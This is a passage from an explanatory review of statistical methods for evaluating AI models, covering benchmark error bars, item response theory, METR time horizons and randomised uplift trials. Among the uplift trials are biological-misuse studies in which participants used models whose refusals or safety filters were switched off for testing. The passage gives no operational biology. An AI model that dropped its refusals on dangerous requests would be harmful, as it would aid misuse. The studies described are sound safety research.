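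The ICLR post did not have results for individual questions, so its analysis could not pair the variants with their originals. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and allowed each template its own level of difficulty. This more careful analysis found a significant change in eight models, twice as many as in the ICLR post, before any correction for testing 20 models. Długosz and colleagues also confirmed that the variants contain larger numbers. When they took this into account, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight.

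One of the original findings held up well. Mirzadeh and colleagues had also added an irrelevant detail to each problem, and the ICLR post found that all 25 models did significantly worse on these versions. Statistics alone could not show whether the models had failed to reason or had assumed that every detail mattered.

### Planning how many sources to use

The 5,000 variants come from only 100 problems, so they are useful for studying how repetition affects precision. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, ran a small maths model on part of the collection and repeatedly drew tests of 100 questions. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each question came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the questions came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. With the larger standard deviation, two equally good models could differ by 10 points by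 chance.

Survey statisticians predict this with the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of questions from each source, and ρ is roughly the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between sources. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74. With 10 variants per template, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.74, or about 7.7, so 100 questions give about as much information as 13 independent ones. With 20 templates, going from 5 variants of each to 10 would lower the standard deviation by only about 2%. A safety test that rephrases a few harmful requests many times could have the same problem.

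Qiu's contribution was to check whether researchers can use this old formula before they run a test. He estimated ρ from 15 of the original problems and predicted how much concentrating the test on 10 templates would increase the standard deviation for the other problems. He predicted a factor of 3.49 and measured 3.52. To get this close, he also had to account for the limited supply of templates, because a test that uses a large share of them varies less from one draw to the next.

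He then tried SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Tasks from the same project have much less in common than variants of a template, with ρ at about 0.04, but 40 tasks drawn from two projects still gave only as much precision as about 26 drawn at random. The results of ten earlier AI systems were enough to predict this loss of precision for a typical new one, so the data needed to plan an evaluation already exist for a well-used benchmark.

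Correcting the error bars afterwards is harder when there are few sources. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the right score only 51% of the time, and resampling whole templates raised this to 85%. Widening the intervals with the earlier estimate of ρ brought coverage to 93% or more, but only for the success rate on a single attempt. For the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts, coverage was still as low as 76%. An estimate of ρ for one model also may not suit another.

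### Whether sampling error is the smaller problem

Recht objected to error bars on the grounds that systematic errors matter more. There is plenty of evidence for such errors, including two kinds that Miller's formulas don't detect. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares a model that has trained on a benchmark to a student who received the exam questions in advance. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that benchmark tasks are often a poor guide to the real tasks they resemble.

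The choice of questions affects scores more on some tests than on others. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) divided the variance of average scores among its sources. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 3%. On a safety test in which other language models judged the answers, the choice of judge and its interactions with the questions and prompts accounted for 73%. The usual error bars for the safety test were less than half as wide as they should have been, and adding questions would narrow them further without reducing the disagreement between judges.

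This supports the objection, but Messing needed a statistical analysis to find out which error was largest and how to reduce it. He projected that using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would halve the standard error on the safety test. Arawjo also recommends correcting the estimate with a small sample of human labels. For example, a model might judge 1,000 answers and call 90% of them safe, after which people check a random 100. If the model called 5 percentage points more of those 100 safe than people did, the corrected estimate is 85%, and its error bar includes the uncertainty from checking only 100.

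Researchers can also look for errors they have not anticipated by comparing a model with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which uses paired comparisons and resamples whole questions, also tests two samples from the same model against each other, where any difference detected must be a false alarm.

Contamination is harder to detect because repeated runs and extra judges don't reveal it. A researcher has to write new questions and compare scores on them with scores on the originals, as Mirzadeh and colleagues did. With only 100 original questions, they could not tell for most of the models whether a drop of a few points was real.

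## Statistical models of model ability and question difficulty

Error bars show how uncertain an average score is, but the average still depends on both the language model's ability and the difficulty of the questions. If model A gets 73% on an easy test and model B gets 50% on a hard one, nobody can rank them from those scores alone. Exam boards have the same problem when pupils take different exams, and they deal with it using item response theory, which estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together.

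The simplest version, the Rasch model, is

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, θ is the ability of whoever is answering, and b is the difficulty of the question. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which is 0 when p is 50% and rises with p.

Suppose other language models have taken both tests, and their results put the easy questions at a difficulty of 0 and the hard ones at 2. Model A's 73% corresponds to log-odds of 1, so its ability is 1 + 0 = 1. Model B's 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, so its ability is 0 + 2 = 2, which makes B the stronger model. The equation predicts that B would get 88% on the easy test and that A would get 27% on the hard one. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty would leave these predictions unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty.

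Aitchison and Ivanova planned a version for their Manifund project with several hidden capabilities instead of a single ability. Two government institutes have since published methods of this kind, and one of the best-known measures of AI progress is based on a similar equation.

### Partial pooling at the AI Security Institute

Results from tests of AI agents are nested. An agent attempts each task several times, and tasks are grouped into subdomains within broader domains such as coding. A single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run, so some groups contain few results. Analysing each group separately gives noisy estimates, while pooling all the results hides the differences between groups.

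*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) offers a Bayesian hierarchical model as a compromise. The team works at the AI Security Institute and includes the physicist Cozmin Ududec. Their method uses partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the average of similar groups, especially when the group has little data.

For example, suppose a language model's success rates on different kinds of task average 50% and typically differ from that by 10 percentage points. On one kind, it succeeds at 8 tasks out of 10. If its true rate there were 50%, a score on 10 tasks would have a standard error of about 16 points, so the 80% score is weak evidence of unusual skill. The observed score gets a weight of 10² / (10² + 15.8²), or 0.29, and the pooled estimate is 50 + 0.29 × 30, about 59%. With 800 successes out of 1,000, the estimate would be about 79%.

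Luettgau and colleagues first tried the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domains. Averaging the two scores would give a similar figure, but Luettgau and colleagues argue that the usual standard error would then be unreliable. In a second demonstration, they compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. With thousands of questions, the hierarchical model and ordinary tests gave much the same differences.

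The third demonstration used GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with four language models and ten attempts per task. On most tasks, the agents either always succeeded or always failed. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, ten identical results would occur on only about one task in 500. Luettgau and colleagues therefore used a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, drawn from a shared distribution. They compared it with a version without task-specific rates and with a null model in which reasoning effort had no effect, using a criterion that estimates how well each version would predict new data and penalises more flexible versions. UK AISI's *HiBayES*, a summary for general readers, reports that the beta-binomial version scored best and that extra reasoning effort improved the performance of some of the language models.

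Luettgau and colleagues say that their framework suits evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. GAIA had only ten attempts per task but 11,650 in all, so it is better evidence that pooling helps with many small groups than that it helps when the whole study is small. The results of a small study depend heavily on the prior, the assumption about likely values that a Bayesian analyst makes before seeing the data. The prior in the first demonstration assumed that a domain would typically differ from the average by roughly 0.1 or less on the log-odds scale, but coding and reasoning were about 1.8 apart. With thousands of answers, the data outweighed this assumption, but with ten answers per domain the same prior would have pulled the two estimates nearly together. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what a prior implies before using it, and point out that readers can dispute a prior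 that researchers have stated.

Their rule for declaring two language models equivalent is harder to defend. It applies when one model's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's. An interval of 20% to 80% contains an interval of 45% to 55%, but the two models could still differ by 25 points. As with the tests of ideal circuits, a small study makes the rule easier to satisfy.

The institute also has a companion framework for automated graders, the language models that score other models' answers. It uses the same kind of equation, with extra terms for who did the grading and for features of the answer, such as its length. If human graders would pass half of a set of answers and the automated grader's leniency adds 0.5 to the log-odds, the automated grader will pass 62% of them. Evaluators can estimate this leniency along with the tested models' abilities if people have also graded some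 of the answers. Another term can show whether the grader is biased toward long answers.

### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction as Ye. They call performance on a benchmark's own questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all similar questions "generalised accuracy". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published their report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), in February 2026.

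Researchers estimated generalised accuracy by fitting mixed models to the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. This type of mixed model closely resembles the Rasch equation, with a fixed parameter for each language model and question difficulties treated as random draws from a distribution. The researchers then averaged each language model's predicted success rate over that distribution.

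NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, gives the results for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The usual formula gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalised accuracy. Repeating each question narrowed the intervals for generalised accuracy, and the mixed model narrowed them further, while the estimates hardly changed. Even so, two language models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population of questions.

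The mixed model's extra precision depends on assumptions, including one about how question difficulty is distributed. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data, and doing so may also expose flaws in a benchmark.

The difficulty estimates showed that chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 language models. The question writers had labelled each question as hard undergraduate, hard graduate or expert level, but the median estimated difficulty was almost the same for all three labels. NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions hard, or that the labels are inaccurate even for people. In either case, an evaluator who wants a harder test for language models should not rely on the labels.

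Mixed models can also separate two reasons for an imperfect score: inconsistent answers to the same question, and worse performance on some questions than on others. The language models averaged about 83% on two tasks from another benchmark, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. They answered any given table problem more consistently than any given logic question, but their performance varied more from one table problem to the next. By Miller's formula, an evaluator with a limited budget would gain relatively more from new questions on the table task and from repeated attempts on the logic task.

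### METR's time horizon

An ability of 2 on the Rasch scale means little to most people. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests what AI agents can do, converts ability into units of human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with 50% success.

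METR's current set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If it has no usable times for a task, it relies on an estimate. An AI agent then attempts each task several times. For each language model, METR fits the curve

log(p / (1 − p)) = β(log h − log t)

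where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the Rasch equation with log h as ability and log t as difficulty, multiplied by a slope.

METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, are close to a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6. With those values, the curve predicts 82% success on one-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks. The 80% horizon, the task length at which it predicts 80% success, is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours.

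Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that 12-hour estimate. METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap that resamples families of similar tasks, then tasks, then attempts. Cotra, who works at METR, says the interval is so wide because the task set has few very long tasks and the model solves most of the others. The human times for long tasks are also more often guesses.

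The shortage of long tasks is an old complaint. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks in the original set took between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models were advancing in 2025. METR (2026) later expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and doubled the number that take at least eight hours, to 31. This reduced the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

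Newer models soon became too capable for the larger set as well. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos and a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), again describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

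A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 12 hours. People often take it to mean that an AI can work alone for that long, but agents usually finish much faster. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a model with a 12-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every 12-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

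In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) tested how much the result for Opus 4.6 depends on choices in the analysis:

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 12 hours |
| Same slope for every language model | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| All attempts at tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Adjustment for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |

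All these values fall inside the published interval. The third row is odd because giving the model a better record on easy tasks shortens its horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, and the data include few long tasks to counteract this.

METR's software also mistakenly penalized steep curves, which inflated the 50% horizons of recent models by up to about a fifth until METR corrected the error in March 2026.

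### What the reanalyses changed

METR publishes its data, so outsiders have tried other statistical models. The statistician Jonas Moss fitted a two-parameter version of item response theory, which educational testers have used since the 1960s. This version allows some tasks to distinguish strong models from weak ones more sharply than others do. Moss (2026), *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty and models ability as following a trend over time.

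Moss found that four growth curves fitted past data about equally well but gave different forecasts. Under steady exponential growth, horizons doubled every 4.3 months, close to METR's own estimate, and language models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success around September 2028. Under one form of accelerating growth, they would reach it around November 2027. A third curve levelled off and almost never reached one month.

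Moss's more dramatic claim was that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. An 80% chance on a task of average difficulty is different from an 80% average over all tasks of the same length. Suppose a model has an 80% chance on the average one-hour task, which is log-odds of 1.4, but half of one-hour tasks are easier by 3 in log-odds and half are harder by 3. It will solve about 99% of the easy ones and 17% of the hard ones, or 58% overall. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Moss calculated 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and less than one minute for tasks chosen at random.

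Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR fits its curve to all the tasks of each length, so its figure is closer to the one for randomly chosen tasks. Moss withdrew his statement that METR measures success on tasks of average difficulty. A statistician who does some work with METR agreed with Moss about which definition to use, but his own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent language models. He suspected that the two analyses differed because Moss had treated guessed task lengths as if they were measured, which makes tasks of the same length seem to vary more in difficulty. He recalled that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured human times. The tenfold correction is therefore doubtful, although the distinction between randomly chosen tasks and tasks of average difficulty is sound.

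In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian, both in Berkeley's statistics department, questioned the assumption that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need to complete it. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, shared by all 26 language models in the data, and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks at the two ends of that range were about equally hard for a language model. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

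Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on task families they had left out of the fitting. The curves did better on average than the common-slope version of METR's method on all 12 accuracy measures. The horizon estimates changed most for language models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. However, when they plotted rescaled abilities from their statistical model instead of horizons, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. The chart may therefore be a better measure of relative ability than of human working time. They did not dispute that the published horizons had grown exponentially.

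METR had already tried flexible curves without success, probably because it fitted a separate one for each language model. Its tests also showed that a common slope predicted performance on new tasks better than individual slopes. Sharing information across language models helped in both cases, as partial pooling does in HiBayES.

The most recent reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), examines the human completion times. METR treats each time as exact and ignores failed human attempts. Carrying the uncertainty in these times through to the final results widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%, and counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger engineers, the doubling time could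 be wrong too.

That pattern supports the view Kwa takes in a note on the method's limitations (METR, 2026). He stands by the long-run trend but writes that he has "no idea" whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

### The costs of modelling

Changing the curve often leaves the ranking of language models unchanged. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a set of maths and programming problems, and also fits a curve in which success decays exponentially with the time humans take. The two approaches gave closely matching rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude. Neither curve explains how a language model solves a problem. The choice of curve matters more when predicting success on tasks longer than any in the data, because the relationship between success and human time could flatten there, as it does between 2 and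 30 minutes.

Assuming a single ability can also mislead, because even a correctly fitted ability score may not correspond to a skill that anyone set out to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard with factor models that psychologists use to study human abilities. The main "ability" in the results appeared to be largely a stand-in for the language model's size. When Kearns added size to the statistical model as a separate influence on capabilities, the fit improved and the dominant factor disappeared.

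The tested language models are also not a random sample. They often come from the same few companies, and many have similar training data, so they may make the same mistakes. The difficulty estimates for GPQA-Diamond describe what was hard for 22 particular systems, and a model with more training in chemistry might answer those questions easily. METR chooses which models to test partly by the risks they may pose and partly by how much work it can manage. It also selects its tasks, and Kwa says that it mostly designs ones that current models can't do but might be able to do within a year or two.

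The methods also require more skill than averaging. Luettgau and colleagues provide free software, but users still have to choose priors and check that the fitting algorithm has settled on a stable answer. NIST notes that AI evaluators seldom use mixed models, which are well established in other fields. Neel Nanda had worried that evaluators would avoid anything highly technical, and METR's choices partly support this. Kwa thought a flexible curve would be better, but METR kept the logistic curve partly so that people could easily understand it. METR also had too few tasks to fit many more parameters, and reproducing the results already took about 300,000 separate fits.

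A better statistical model would still not show how much time an AI saves its users. Kwa points out that the saving depends on how long they spend writing prompts, waiting and checking the output, none of which METR's task data include. METR has studied time savings separately, in a randomised trial with software developers.

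## Randomised trials of what AI adds to human work

A benchmark score or a time horizon describes what a model does by itself, not what changes for a person who gets access to it. That person may already know the answer, ask the wrong question, or miss a mistake in the reply. An employer who hopes for faster work and a safety team worried about misuse both need to know how people do with the model and how the same people would have done without it. The difference is often called uplift, though organisations use the word inconsistently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND, an American research institute, uses it to mean any improvement in human performance, while OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model.

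Early adopters of AI may differ from other people in skill or motivation, so researchers who want to measure uplift assign access at random. The treatment group usually gets access to a model, while the control group uses an alternative such as ordinary web search. Any effect is relative to that alternative.

An intention-to-treat analysis keeps all participants in the group they were randomly assigned to, including those who had access to the model and never used it. This keeps the groups comparable and measures the effect of offering access. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a trial of a given size has a good chance, usually 80%, of detecting.

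### METR's trial with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's randomised trial with 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed tasks that their project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden. When AI was allowed, most used a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

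The trial randomised tasks rather than developers, so each developer worked under both conditions. Had it randomised developers, the two groups of eight could easily have differed in skill. Fixing the list of tasks in advance also gave the trial a stable outcome measure. Earlier studies had counted lines of code or submitted changes, which AI can increase even when no more work gets done.

The estimand was the percentage change in average task time when AI was allowed. In the raw averages, tasks took 34% longer with AI allowed. By chance, those tasks were slightly harder, judging by forecasts developers made before the coin flips. After adjusting for this, Becker and colleagues estimated that allowing AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. This is an intention-to-treat estimate, because developers could choose not to use AI when it was allowed. In a sample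 of screen recordings, they made that choice in about 16% of such tasks.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts a cut of 38%. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, so their error was specifically about AI. Surveys of how much time people think AI saves them may contain the same error.

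Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with their projects and the size of the code. They warned that the sample was too small to support so many comparisons. The result applies to experts working on mature software with early-2025 tools, and they thought people starting new projects might well have gained time.

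### When people refuse to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that the data gave an unreliable signal. For the returning developers, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

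The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they were holding back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. Overall, it would save 25% of the developer's time. If the developer submits only the second five, even a perfectly randomised trial will find no effect. That result is correct for the submitted tasks, but the trial was meant to measure the effect across all ten.

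Dropping out after random assignment is more damaging because it biases the comparison between the groups. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. If people finish only the easier tasks in that group, working without AI will look faster than it is. Time was also hard to measure because developers often did something else while waiting for an AI agent to finish.

METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), gives an idea of how much larger. Its overall estimate was a speed-up of about 6%, which rose to about 20% under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour large benefits, though the author did not offer the higher figure as a best guess.

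METR considered several other designs. Randomising developers instead of tasks would stop them from holding back tasks, but even fewer people would agree to work entirely without AI, and the trial would have less statistical power. Shorter, better-paid experiments might get more people to follow the rules.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of another design. All participants had the same task, to make a program for training a model run faster, and were randomly assigned to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, so the design avoids the main reason people refuse to take part. But its estimand is different, because it measures what the newer model adds to the older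 one on a single task. It can't show how either model compares with working unaided.

### OpenAI's 2024 study and the disputed correction

Safety researchers use the same kind of trial to test whether a model would help someone do harm. In an early RAND study, 15 teams planned a hypothetical biological attack, some with a language model and some without. The viability of their plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64), according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026).

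OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Participants answered written questions on five topics, and graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. The experts with GPT-4 had a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions, so the difference does not show that experts benefit more.

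OpenAI tested five measures on five tasks in two groups of people, for a total of 50 comparisons. After a Bonferroni correction, none of the differences was significant. OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only comparison.

Walsh (2024) describes a mixed reception in which the main objection was to this correction. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction is meant for researchers who try many unrelated hypotheses and report whichever one succeeds. He saw one obvious hypothesis here, that access to the model makes people more accurate. He thought the correction was unnecessary and had hidden a result that should have caused concern.

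The correction certainly made real effects harder to detect. With 25 people in each group, an uncorrected one-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. If OpenAI divided the threshold by all 50 tests, the difference had to be well over one standard deviation to have the same chance of being detected. Marcus's objection is sound for a study with one main question. But OpenAI had listed five measures, and a researcher who picks total accuracy after seeing the results is also choosing among several tests.

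Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He pointed out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen 1 time in 32 if the tasks were independent coin tosses. But the same people did all five tasks, so a group that had better biologists by chance would probably lead on every one. He also noted that four of 25 experts with the model reached a worrying score on one task, compared with one of 25 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 17% of the time.

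Marcus called for a larger study with a single test, registered in advance and left uncorrected.

### The 2026 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported an eight-week trial in 2025 in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a set of practical tasks. Researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading language models with some safety filters switched off. The registered primary outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks.

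The methods came largely from clinical trials. An independent statistician carried out the randomisation, the staff who assessed the results did not know the group assignments, and the analysis plan defined its estimands according to a guideline for drug trials. The researchers changed the planned significance test and relaxed one success criterion, both before they learned the assignments. Two of them, Hong and Xavier Roberts-Gaal, also worked on *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an interview study with 16 people who have run such trials. It lists Hong at Johns Hopkins and Roberts-Gaal at Harvard. These affiliations don't show whether either trained in statistics.

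Four of the 77 people with language models completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62, p = 0.759).

The result for one of the individual tasks depended on which participants the analysis included. By intention to treat, 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). People who stay to the end may differ from those who leave, so the second comparison is no longer fully randomised. Hong and colleagues did not correct for their four secondary outcomes, reasoning that each measured a separate skill. A Bonferroni correction would have lowered the threshold to 0.0125, and neither result would have been significant.

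Because so few people finished, the researchers later fitted a Bayesian hierarchical model to all five tasks. They estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. For the core sequence, partial pooling moved the estimate from 0.79 to 1.32, closer to the other results, most of which favoured the language models. A separate analysis of how far people got in each task gave a probability of benefit between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Both are reasonable ways to use sparse data, but the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how sparse the data were.

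Novices did much better with AI when the work was done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17% (odds ratio 4.16, interval 2.63 to 6.87). The two trials don't contradict each other, because they measured different outcomes, but a safety team that ran only one of them could draw the wrong conclusion.

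### When a null result is mistaken for safety

The usual statistical rules make it hard to claim an effect, because a false positive in a drug trial puts a useless product on the market. Unlike a drug maker, a company that tests a model for danger would like to find no effect, and a small trial makes that result more likely. OpenAI wrote that its sample could detect only very large effects, and that false negatives may do far more harm than false positives in this kind of work. Even so, a summary on the DeepLearning.AI website, *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, described GPT-4 as "no more risky than online search".

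The laboratory trial shows how a carefully planned study can end up too small. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 90% power, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% and 40.4%. The formula then gives about 72, close to the 75 they planned for.

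The actual rate without language models was 6.6%. To detect a doubling to 13.2%, the trial would have needed nearly 350 people in each group. It had 76 or 77, which gave it only about a 40% chance of detecting a doubling. The smallest effect it could detect with 80% power was roughly a tripling, to about 20%. Hong and colleagues made similar calculations and called their trial underpowered.

A finding of "no significant effect" was therefore likely even if the models had doubled the success rate. The interval is more informative, because its upper end of 2.62 is evidence against a tripling but not against a doubling. A company that wants to claim its model is safe could follow the rule for generic drugs, which would require it to show that the uplift is below an agreed limit.

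Someone would still have to set the limit, and OpenAI found no agreement on how much extra help would be dangerous. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, want researchers to fix their criteria in advance, which prevents a company from moving the threshold after seeing the results. Their framework counts uplift as "material" only if it is both statistically significant and large enough to matter, so a weak study can still produce a reassuring result by failing to detect a real effect.

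Their own study also shows how a design can lose the benefit of randomisation. One group planned without a model on the first day and revised its plans with a model on the second. Nobody revised without a model, so any improvement on the second day could have come from the model or from the extra time. Their other comparison, between people who planned with and without the model from the start, does not have this problem.

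*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, partly because many published findings in other fields have failed to replicate. That is sensible for a company advertising that its product saves time, but in the laboratory example, a one-sided test at that level would detect a doubling only about 12% of the time. The guidelines also recommend reporting effect sizes with intervals, which are more useful for a safety decision than either threshold.

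In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) argue that uplift studies should give up significance tests altogether and describe in detail how AI changes what people do. They think statistical power matters little because regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer from these studies. But several AI companies have published frameworks that tie a model's release to risk thresholds, so someone has to decide whether a model has crossed one. A detailed description can explain why participants failed, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how often other people would succeed.

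### Trials that finish after the next model

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out while the laboratory trial was running, so participants received them partway through. The trial therefore tested access to whatever models three companies offered that summer, rather than any particular model. METR (2026) notes in its lessons from the trial that such studies can take many weeks, while a company often has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

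A null result also goes out of date sooner than a positive one. If people gain from one model, they will probably gain from a better one, but if they don't gain from a weak model, they may still gain from its successor. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the participants' conversations and found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice and that models from 2026 were more accurate. The original result may therefore reflect errors that newer models no longer make, rather than a lasting limit on what people can learn from text. This kind of analysis is much faster than a new trial, but better advice doesn't guarantee better laboratory work.

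The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed have tried to make trials quicker to repeat. A summary of their study, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, lists standard task libraries and testing systems that record which version of a model people used. With these, a team could run the same trial on each new model instead of designing one from scratch, though it would still have to recruit people and wait for them to do the work. METR advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, and to decide in advance which results would trigger their use.

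## Whether reporting standards changed

Papers that recommend better statistics can't show whether other researchers follow the advice. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review led from Oxford, counts ordinary practices across 445 language-model benchmarks. The review isn't entirely independent of the researchers recommending better statistics, because its authors include Luettgau and Ududec, who built HiBayES.

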